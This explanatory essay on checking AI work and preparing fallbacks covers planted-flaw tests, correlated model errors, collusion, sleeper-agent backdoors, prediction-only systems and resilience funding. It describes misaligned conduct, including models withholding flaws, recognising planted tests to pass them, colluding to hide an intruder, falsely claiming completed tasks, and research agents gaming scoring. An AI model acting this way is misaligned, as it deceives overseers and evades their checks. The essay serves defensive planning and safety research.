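A correct proof can also come with a misleading account of its origins. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The kernel can't detect a missing citation. Readers also can't learn much about a model's weaknesses from its successes alone, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

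### Leads that people can reproduce

A lead is a claim that people can test for themselves, such as a report that a particular input crashes a program. The model may have needed days to find the input, but an engineer can try it in minutes. Other examples are a report of a suspicious login at a stated time and a suggested chemical that a laboratory can test against a virus.

Trying to reproduce a model's finding can expose a false report, so the outside firms in Project Glasswing could check thousands of Claude's findings without trusting Claude. A model's assurance that it has finished a job is much weaker evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

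A misaligned model could still do harm by sending too many leads. Suppose a team can test 20 leads a day. If the model sends 20 and half are real, the team confirms 10 flaws. If the model adds 180 worthless leads and the team picks at random, it confirms about one. The team could ask the model to rank the leads, but then it would be relying on the model's judgement again.

Omission is the more serious problem. A team that confirms all 20 of the model's leads still doesn't know whether the model found a 21st flaw and left it out.

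### Planting flaws to test for omissions

If the model fails to report a flaw, the team has nothing to reproduce, so it has to create a case in which the team already knows the answer. It can plant flaws in a copy of its software, have the model search the copy, and see whether the model reports them all.

Suppose the model is good enough to find every flaw but withholds a random share w of them. It reports any one planted flaw with probability 1 − w, and all n with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. The probability that the team catches it is therefore

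1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If the model withholds 10 per cent of the flaws and the team plants 20, the team has an 88 per cent chance of catching it. With 29 planted flaws, the chance rises above 95 per cent. If the model withholds only 1 per cent, the team has an 18 per cent chance of catching it with 20 planted flaws and would need 299 to reach 95 per cent.

Even an honest model misses some flaws. Suppose the team knows that an honest model finds 80 per cent of planted flaws. A model that finds as many but withholds a tenth of them would report 72 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest model, the team would need about 170 planted flaws. With fewer, the test still gives a rough estimate of how many flaws go unreported, whether missed or withheld. If the model reports 16 of 20 planted flaws and 80 real ones, about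 20 real ones probably remain unreported, provided that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

The test fails if the model can tell which flaws are planted. If it recognises 18 of the 20 and reports those, only the other two still test it, and the chance of catching it falls from 88 to 19 per cent. If it recognises all 20, it can get a perfect score by reporting them while still withholding real flaws, and the team would then trust it more than before the test.

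The test also fails if the model withholds only the few flaws that matter. Suppose the software has 1,000 real flaws and the model hides the three that would let an intruder take complete control. Even if planted flaws were as likely as real ones to be of that kind, 20 of them would expose the model only about 6 per cent of the time. If none of the planted flaws is of that kind, they can't expose it. The team could plant more of the dangerous kind, but it would have to guess which flaws the model would hide.

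Flaws that staff have found themselves and not yet published or fixed are good material for testing the model. They are real, so nothing about them looks artificial, and some will be serious. An organisation can get them only if its staff still search for flaws without AI, a practice that also keeps the fallback time short.

### Forecasts and alarms

People can check a forecast only after the event. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

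(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a model that scores 0.10 over hundreds of similar questions is clearly useful.

The score is a poor test of a forecast about a single rare disaster. Suppose a dam has a 20 per cent chance of failing this year, and a misaligned model puts it at 1 per cent. Four times in five the dam will hold, and the misleading forecast will look better, scoring 0.0001 against 0.04 for an honest forecast of 20 per cent (lower is better). A long and accurate record on ordinary questions doesn't rule out this kind of deception, because the model could be honest about everything except the dam.

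Alarms have a similar weakness. Staff discover a false alarm when they investigate it, but they may discover a missed incident only after the damage is done. They can measure misses sooner by staging incidents, such as a mock intrusion, but this is a planted-flaw test and has the same limits. A simple rule is also worth keeping alongside the AI, such as a flood alarm that sounds when water passes a fixed mark. It will be less sensitive than the AI, but people can test it with a bucket of water.

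### Summaries, priorities and advice

A person can check each sentence of a summary against its source, but finding an important omission requires rereading the source itself. If a model ignores one crucial report out of 1,000, someone rereading the reports at random would have to read 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Wijk and colleagues used AI summaries of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack because they had no time for that much reading.

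Priorities and advice are harder still to check, because even a person who has read everything may not know the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is 19th-century physicists, who widely believed, without evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

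Training can make such errors harder to find, even if the model has no hidden aim. Developers reward work that reviewers approve of, so training mostly removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 50 arithmetic mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 50 bad assumptions, of which they catch 10 per cent. Reviewers then catch half of the mistakes. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next 1,000 reports will contain five arithmetic mistakes and 45 bad assumptions. That is half as many mistakes as before, but reviewers will catch only 18 per cent of them.

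A team can often ask for the same help in a form that is easier to check. It can ask a model for a short program to label thousands of log entries instead of having the model label them directly. An engineer can read 40 lines of code, and the program will apply the same rule to every entry. The team can also ask for a list of claims with the source of each, instead of a general conclusion, and then follow up each claim. It will still have to search for anything the list omits, as it would under Davidson's proposal to compare separate AI and human lists of defensive projects.

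### Actions taken with authority

If a model can act without approval, people may find a mistake only after it has done harm. Suppose an AI agent can approve 100 payments a minute and an auditor checks the records once an hour. Even if the auditor recognises a fault on sight, it may already have affected 6,000 payments.

How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the action in time. Staff can restore a website that an agent wrongly took offline, but they can't recover the only copy of a log it deleted, and they may have lost the evidence of what else the agent did. A planner can estimate how long staff would take to notice and reverse a bad action, and compare the total with the deadline.

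Requiring a person's approval before a model acts turns the action into advice. That helps only if the person has enough time and information to judge the advice. Someone who has to approve an action every ten seconds will probably approve nearly all of them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI's plan can't be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. An AI that understands the consequences of actions much better than people do can propose plans whose results they can't foresee. People who expect AI to help solve the problems of AI often assume that checking work is easier than doing it, but Yudkowsky rejected this for the work he considers most important.

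Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this was probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He argued that experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could use alignment research from an AI without being able to do that research themselves.

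In December John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, published a short reply to this general idea, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the intuition that checking is easier than generating from puzzles such as solving equations or guessing passwords. Computer scientists group such problems together because their solutions are easy to check, so these problems can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

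One answer to Wentworth is that the person checking can demand more from the producer. A buyer can insist on a program that comes with a proof that it stops. Lean works this way. But the buyer has to be able to state the requirement exactly, which is possible for "this program stops" and much harder for "this plan will protect the city".

Wentworth had also used portable air conditioners as an example in April 2022. Many have a single hose that blows hot air outdoors, which draws warm outside air in to replace it. Wentworth considered a two-hose design clearly better, yet customers rated the single-hose machines highly. They could feel the cold air in front of the machine but were less likely to notice the warm air entering elsewhere. Christiano replied in the comments that Wentworth was overestimating the difference between the designs. Even if Christiano is right, the example shows how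 customers can check an obvious benefit and miss a hidden drawback.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Christiano's evidence comes from fields in which people can try an idea, see it fail and try again. Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that people would have to get right the first time. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar concern about alignment research. They accept that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing, but argue that people who wrongly judge an AI safe could deploy it and suffer a catastrophe before they discover the error.

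A mathematician can probably check most of the proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts far more easily than find them, which supports Christiano. But each result took, on average, computing equal to about three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model can therefore produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. In a crisis, human checking could be the slowest stage of the response even if it takes a tenth of the effort of doing the work by hand.

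### AI help in repairing AI

Researchers have begun to use AI to correct bad behaviour in other AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds, including deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

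For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100, the method closed 45 of the 60 points between the starting score and 100, or 75 per cent of the gap. The agents worked against three to five tests for each behaviour, and the program combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, instead of the 60 per cent that an ordinary average would give, so agents could not do well by neglecting one test.

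Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved results on another test that the agents had not seen. The best methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven behaviours that people worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. The result still shows that AI can supply many promising methods for people to develop.

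Anyone with the necessary hardware can check a training method without trusting the agent that proposed it, by retraining the model and measuring whether it lies less often. The unseen test worked like a set of planted flaws, because the agents didn't know what was in it.

Such precautions were necessary because some agents cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents used training data that imitated the tests or disguised a banned step. None of the flagged attempts became a method that the paper reports. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

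People can't check a repair this way if nobody has measured the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no test for the agents to work against, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to attract attention. Other failures might appear only when a model works independently for days, but these experiments trained each model for half an hour. A method could also damage an untested ability, since the main experiments checked only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

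The paper's title reflects this limit better than the title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which claims that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, without restricting the claim to well-characterised ones.

One experiment came closer to repairing a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced it.

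A model can also pass ten tests without being safe. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it will pass all ten only once in ten billion times. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that it can recognise tests in general and behave well on all of them, it will pass all ten at least one time in 20. Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers could mistakenly treat related results as independent even if every individual result is correct. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the problem of turning examples of a new failure into tests that a model would struggle to recognise.

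In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging research by its output from judging it by the process that produced it. He suggests that AI could do much of the experimental work needed to improve both kinds of evaluation. People who distrust the model can still use its experiments to the extent that they can repeat them, but they can take its conclusion that the next model is safe only as advice.

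### A table for planners

A single AI product often gives several kinds of help, so a planner should sort its outputs separately.

| Form of help | How people check it | What a misaligned model could still spoil | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code with a machine-checked proof | Read the statement and run the checker | The choice of statement, or anything it doesn't cover | Statements that people have written and agreed on |
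| Leads | Reproduce each one | Omit important leads or bury them among useless ones | Staff to test leads, and unpublished flaws for testing the model |
| Forecasts and alarms | Compare them with later events | Mislead people about one rare event | Past records, staged incidents and a simple backup alarm |
| Summaries, priorities and advice | Redo much of the work | Leave things out or distort their importance | People who can form their own view before they see the model's |
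| Actions | Inspect the results and reverse mistakes | Do harm before anyone notices | Independent records, and a tested way to undo each action |

The security team's case shows how a planner might use the table. The team can deal with an intrusion in six hours with AI or five days without it, and the damage becomes irreversible after four days. Suppose the team learns that its model may be misaligned just after the model has produced a list of 40 compromised accounts, a script to disable them and a summary of the attack.

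The team doesn't have to start again. It might confirm the accounts in three hours and read the script in one. The summary can't show that no other accounts are compromised, so the staff search the logs themselves, which takes another 60 hours. They finish after 64 hours instead of 120 and meet the deadline. If the model had also had permission to change the team's systems, the staff would first have to find out what it had changed, and they might not finish in time.

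## Preparing alternatives: other models, self-run models and people

The security team in the last example spent 60 hours searching its logs by hand because it had no other tool it trusted. With a second model ready, the search might have taken an afternoon. An organisation can arrange several substitutes before a crisis. Another company's model is the most likely to fail for the same reason as the suspect model, because it is the most similar. People have the least in common with the suspect model, but they are slow and expensive to keep ready.

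### Another company's model

A second supplier is the easiest substitute to arrange. The team needs an account, a few days of testing and, for security work, the supplier's approval. The team should get approval first, because OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for defenders only after the attack was over. Shelby advises against building on features that only one supplier offers, because they make switching harder.

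How much a second model helps depends on how often both are wrong together. If each is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4 per cent of cases (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09). When the first model is wrong, the second is then also wrong 64 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent.

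*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four choices, two models picking a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

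The 60 per cent covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation of 0.6. When two models give different wrong answers, the user at least knows that something is wrong, so it matters how often their wrong answers match. The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time if their errors are independent and 60 per cent of the time if their errors are correlated.

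| Each model wrong 10% of the time | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| The models disagree | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.4% | 4.3% |

When the correlated pair agrees, its answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong, yet the pair looks more dependable because it disagrees half as often.

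Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. A simplified version of their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. For the correlated pair in the table, the measure is (0.902 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.48. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models that resembled it. If a team picks the most capable rival model for a second opinion, that model may therefore judge the first model's answers leniently.

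Both studies used models that are now old, and most of their tests were questions with known answers, unlike the problems that arise in a crisis. If two models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the correlation of about 0.44 that Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred from AI judges would make both wrong in about 5 per cent. A team can get a better figure by testing two models on 200 of its own past incidents. If each model gets 20 wrong, both would be wrong on about two of the same incidents if their errors were independent. If both were wrong on 13, the correlation would be about 0.6.

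### When the models share an aim

Two models that share a hidden aim are more dangerous than two that share blind spots, because the aim determines which cases they get wrong. Suppose a team has two models check 10,000 log entries, five of which show how an intruder can get back in. If both models are honest and they miss the same 6.4 per cent of entries, there is still about a 72 per cent chance that at least one model catches each of the five. If both are trying to protect the intruder, they can label 9,995 entries correctly and miss exactly those five. Their joint error rate would then be 0.05 per cent, less than a hundredth of the honest pair's, so tests of how often two models err together would rate them as the safer pair.

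Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks people can prevent such cooperation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argues that a group of advanced AI systems need not act as a single opponent, though people often picture it that way. For the group to deceive its users, every system able to expose the deception has to take part, and their false answers have to fit together. Developers can make this difficult by training the systems differently, giving them different information, limiting what they can say to each other, and rewarding some for finding faults in the others' work. A system with a narrow task that ends when it delivers its answer also has less reason to join a long-term plan. People could then use the group without trusting any one member.

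Yudkowsky rejected this kind of scheme in *AGI Ruin*. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason about each other's code and reach agreements that humans can't join, so twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Demski's point about similar training is a problem for Drexler even with weaker systems, because two models that learned the same aim could each leave out the same fact without communicating.

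The Hugging Face attack supports Drexler's account of when collusion happens, though it doesn't show that his remedy works. Hundreds of agents cooperated, but nearly all were copies of one model, with similar tasks and a shared message board. Drexler would have removed all three conditions, but nobody has run the same test with models that came from several developers and couldn't communicate with each other.

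A security team can't retrain the models it buys, but it can copy some of these conditions. It could have one model list the compromised accounts, then have another company's model make its own list in a fresh session, without seeing the first, to catch any accounts that were missed. This doubles the cost of the AI work, and someone has to compare the lists. Companies increasingly sell agents with long memories and access to many tools, which are more useful for ordinary work but further from what Drexler recommends.

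### An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines

A model that an organisation runs on its own hardware is safe from withdrawal and changes only when the organisation replaces it. Shelby warns that a model reached through a supplier's interface may change without notice, so last month's test results may not apply to the current model.

Preparing to run a model takes more time and money than opening a second account. Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 during the attack partly because running models is its business. A hospital might need weeks to buy the hardware and find someone who can operate it. Ten hospitals could share one machine for a tenth of the cost each, but if all ten were attacked at once, they would have to take turns using it.

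Vetting can establish a lot about such a model. Staff can confirm that their file is identical to the one the developer published. They can run it on a machine with no outside connection, so that it can't send data out or act on other systems. They can give it real attack code from old incidents to see whether it refuses, and compare its answers with what their own investigators found.

Vetting can't establish that a model will behave the same way in every situation. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. A team vetting such a model in 2023 would probably have approved it. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and training the models on examples designed to provoke it taught some of them to hide it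 better.

People who have a model's parameters can also examine its internal activity, which users of a hosted model can't do themselves. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier reading this activity could predict with high accuracy when these models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had put the fault there on purpose and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A model that became misaligned by accident might not show such a clear signal.

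The staff should also find out where the model came from. Some developers train open models on the answers of leading closed ones, so a model with a different name may have been trained on the suspect model's answers. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, even though the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model. That is a reason to choose a fallback model with a different base, although models can still pick up traits from text that openly displays them.

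### Systems built to predict

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build AI with no aims of its own. In February 2025, he and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain what it observes, and another would weigh all the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

Suppose staff notice a strange login. The system assigns a 70 per cent probability to an employee travelling and 30 per cent to a stolen password. The chance of a second login tonight is 10 per cent if the employee is travelling and 80 per cent if the password was stolen. The overall chance is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31 per cent. A system that used only the likelier explanation would estimate 10 per cent, and the staff might go home as a result.

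Bengio and his co-authors also want to use such a system as a guard on AI agents. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and the guard blocks 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the rest. People would have to review about 52 blocked actions a day instead of 1,000, and one harmful action would get through roughly every ten days.

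A system without aims is attractive in a crisis because it has no reason to protect another AI. Critics of the general idea reply that a predictor can become part of an agent once someone connects it to software that acts on its answers, and people will be tempted to do this because it is faster. A published forecast can also change what it predicts, as when a warning of a bank run starts one. Training meant to produce pure prediction could still produce something else, which is the problem that makes models suspect in the first place.

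In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops Scientist AI, with about $30 million in funding. No finished version as capable as today's leading models seems to be available. For now a planner can apply the same principle by asking existing models for probabilities and giving them no power to act. That removes some dangers but doesn't make the models honest.

### AI that hunts other AI

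A government facing an AI that had spread across the world's computers might consider releasing another AI to find and disable it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Michael Vermeer examined this idea along with drastic ways of disrupting networks and electronics worldwide. He concluded that such options were unlikely to be dependable and could do great damage.

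For an organisation that distrusts its models, the hunting AI is the least attractive substitute. To be useful, it would have to enter other people's systems, act faster than anyone could approve its actions, and be at least as capable as its target. An AI with those powers would be very hard to stop if it turned out to be misaligned. Its designers would also have to be sure that it would treat the target as an enemy. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents towards their peers makes that harder to assume.

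Limiting in advance what AI can reach is less dramatic and more likely to work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of lost control. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a deviation.

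They advise giving each system only the permissions its task requires, asking what else it could do with those permissions, and making emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. For example, a hospital's AI that schedules operations may need to read the theatre calendar, but it doesn't need to change drug orders. If its access is limited to the calendar, staff who come to distrust it only have to check the calendar.

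Stix and colleagues argue that these limits would be necessary even if researchers solved alignment, because an ordinary malfunction in a system with too much access could also cause a disaster. Their argument is theoretical. They think society will very likely face a threat of losing control of AI at some point, but they don't estimate the probability. They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant more access, so the person who can change permissions should probably not be the one who talks to the AI all day.

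### People and ordinary software

People who work without AI are the only substitute completely unaffected by the discovery that a model is misaligned. Drills keep the fallback time short, but a drill that lasts only a morning doesn't show whether enough staff are available to work nights for a week. An organisation therefore needs a rota of named staff as well as a plan, and those staff must be able to start the work without asking an AI for instructions. Printed telephone numbers and an offline copy of the procedures cost almost nothing.

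Ordinary software can serve as a backup for some AI systems. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces a set of fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. If the bank maintains the old rules instead of deleting them, it can return to them within hours, though it would have to accept more false alarms for a while. Keeping the rules up to date takes a few days' work each month because criminals change their methods. Managers may find this work hard to defend if nobody has used the old system for three years.

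Organisations can also reduce the work their fallback must handle by installing fewer changes at once. Suppose a bank has 100 patches waiting, each with a 1 per cent chance of breaking something. If it installs them all in one night, the chance of at least one breakage is 63 per cent. To find the cause, staff could remove half the patches, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat with the half that contains it. With 100 patches, this takes up to seven rounds. If the bank installed only ten patches, the chance of a breakage would be under 10 per cent, and finding the cause would take at most four rounds.

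Smaller batches make it less likely that several faults appear together and give staff time to deal with each, although they don't reduce the total number of faulty patches. The bank can also limit how many machines it updates at a time. If its staff and backup systems can handle 20 per cent of normal payments, it should update no more than 20 per cent of its payment machines at once, so that a bad patch disables only as much capacity as the bank can replace.

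Patching in five rounds, with a day's observation after each, takes five days, and attackers can still use the flaw on unpatched machines during that time. The limit therefore needs an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. VulnCheck's figures suggest that this would cover only about one flaw in 70. Every patch will seem urgent to someone, so the bank should decide beforehand who can grant the exception.

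### How banks could test their readiness

Institutions have started to talk about "AI resilience" without agreeing on what to test. For *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, ITPro consulted more than 50 experts, most of whom defined the term according to their own field. Backup teams think of it as restoring a system after an agent has corrupted it, while infrastructure teams think of it as being able to switch away from a model that goes down or costs too much. A company can easily be prepared for only one of these problems.

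British banks can build on rules that have applied in full since 2025. Regulators require them to identify the services that matter most to customers, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby points out that rules about trustworthy AI, such as the EU AI Act, deal with whether a system is safe, fair and accurate. A bank could meet those rules and still have no way to serve customers without the system.

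His proposal sorts each use of AI by how the bank would manage without it. A use is substitutable if the bank could switch to another model or supplier within an acceptable time, degradable if it could fall back on a slower or simpler method, and irreducible if the service would stop. Important services that depend on an irreducible use of AI need the board's attention. A use can move from one category to another without anyone deciding that it should, as in his example of the firm that shrinks its contact centre.

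Shelby wants banks to set a limit for wrong answers as well as for outages. They would regularly test the AI on cases with known answers and switch to the fallback when its mistakes exceeded the limit. Suppose a model normally gets 1 per cent of cases wrong and the bank tests it on 500 a day. If more than ten mistakes trigger the alarm, the bank will have a false alarm about once every 75 days. If the error rate rises to 3 per cent, the alarm will sound on nearly nine days in ten.

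This would catch a model that had slowly become less accurate, but a misaligned model that recognised the test cases could pass. Shelby's examples are invented, and he acknowledges that his categories are matters of judgement. No bank has yet published results from the method.

### How countries could test theirs

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* applies a similar idea to whole countries. It groups measurements into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as reliance on digital services, coping capacity covers what is available in the first response to a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures. For cyberattacks, coping capacity could include the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install patches. Anthropic's dashboard has no figure for patching speed.

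The framework's creators tried it on Australia with public data. They found possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, better screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and better security practice across government. They didn't attempt an overall score in this first trial, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia's resilience was adequate without a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries. They couldn't find an existing cybersecurity index with usable detail.

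The framework's possible signs of adaptive capacity include AI that predicts attacks and AI that monitors for outbreaks, so a country could improve its result by adopting more AI even as it became less able to manage without it. Adding fallback times for a few essential services would correct this. Regulators could collect them by having each hospital or water company work without AI for a day and report what it could still do.

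*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy, because experts disagree so much about what AI will do that a plan built around one forecast may fail. It criticises the present approach as "wait-and-see".

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more selfish reason. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack, whatever safety devices people add. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents common. A country's net gain from AI is then its benefits minus the damage from these accidents, so a late adopter that handles them well could overtake an early one that doesn't.

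Suppose two countries each gain 100 units a year from AI. The first starts now and loses 40 units a year to accidents. The second spends two years preparing, then starts and loses 20 a year. The second catches up eight years after the first started, and then stays ahead. The example assumes that the first country doesn't learn from its accidents and that the two-year delay does no other harm, such as losing the second a military advantage. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, and they leave out who within a country gains or loses.

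### What the OpenAI Foundation is paying for

Fallbacks cost money even in years when nobody needs them, so it matters who will pay. The largest announced commitment is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation divides the sum between two programmes, one on life sciences and curing diseases and one on AI resilience, but doesn't give the share of each. ITPro describes the full $25 billion as being for "societal resilience in the age of AI".

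The Foundation's Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists the four areas that the resilience programme will fund first:

- biological defence, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks;
- security for important organisations that can't afford advanced defences;
- the safety of AI models, including independent bodies to evaluate them;
- research on how AI affects young people.

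When Zaremba wrote, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. It had said in an earlier update that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes, which also cover jobs and community projects.

People could use much of the biological work, like Buterin's air filters, whether or not they trust any AI. None of the four areas explicitly covers staffed manual routes or practice without AI. The Foundation could fund some of this under its area on security for poorer organisations, but a grant to buy AI defences would increase dependence, while a grant to employ two more security staff would reduce it.

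Critics see a conflict of interest in the Foundation's position. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment published a year after OpenAI's restructuring, objects that almost the same people govern the Foundation and the company. All but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of those two is Paul Christiano, whose views on checking AI's work came up earlier and who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

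The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The restructuring came late that year, so later figures should be a fairer guide. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the arrangement as a strength, because the Foundation will have more to give as the company succeeds. But a grant that slowed sales of OpenAI's models would also reduce the money available for other grants.

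The conflict matters much more for some grants than for others. An air filter works equally well whoever paid for it, and anybody can test it, whereas an evaluation of OpenAI's models is harder to check, and the evaluator may hope for another grant. SecureBio, a non-profit that received a grant for an early-warning system for outbreaks, also evaluates models from OpenAI and other companies. It says the grant will not influence what it publishes about them, and that the Foundation agrees. A public promise helps, but outsiders would struggle to notice if an evaluator gradually became more lenient.

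OpenAI the company has separately committed to support the security of essential American services with AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). A small water company with no security team could gain a lot from this, but it would also come to rely on the supplier whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Before accepting, it could ask that part of the training cover working without the tools, and ask for help keeping a copy of its controls that staff can operate by hand.
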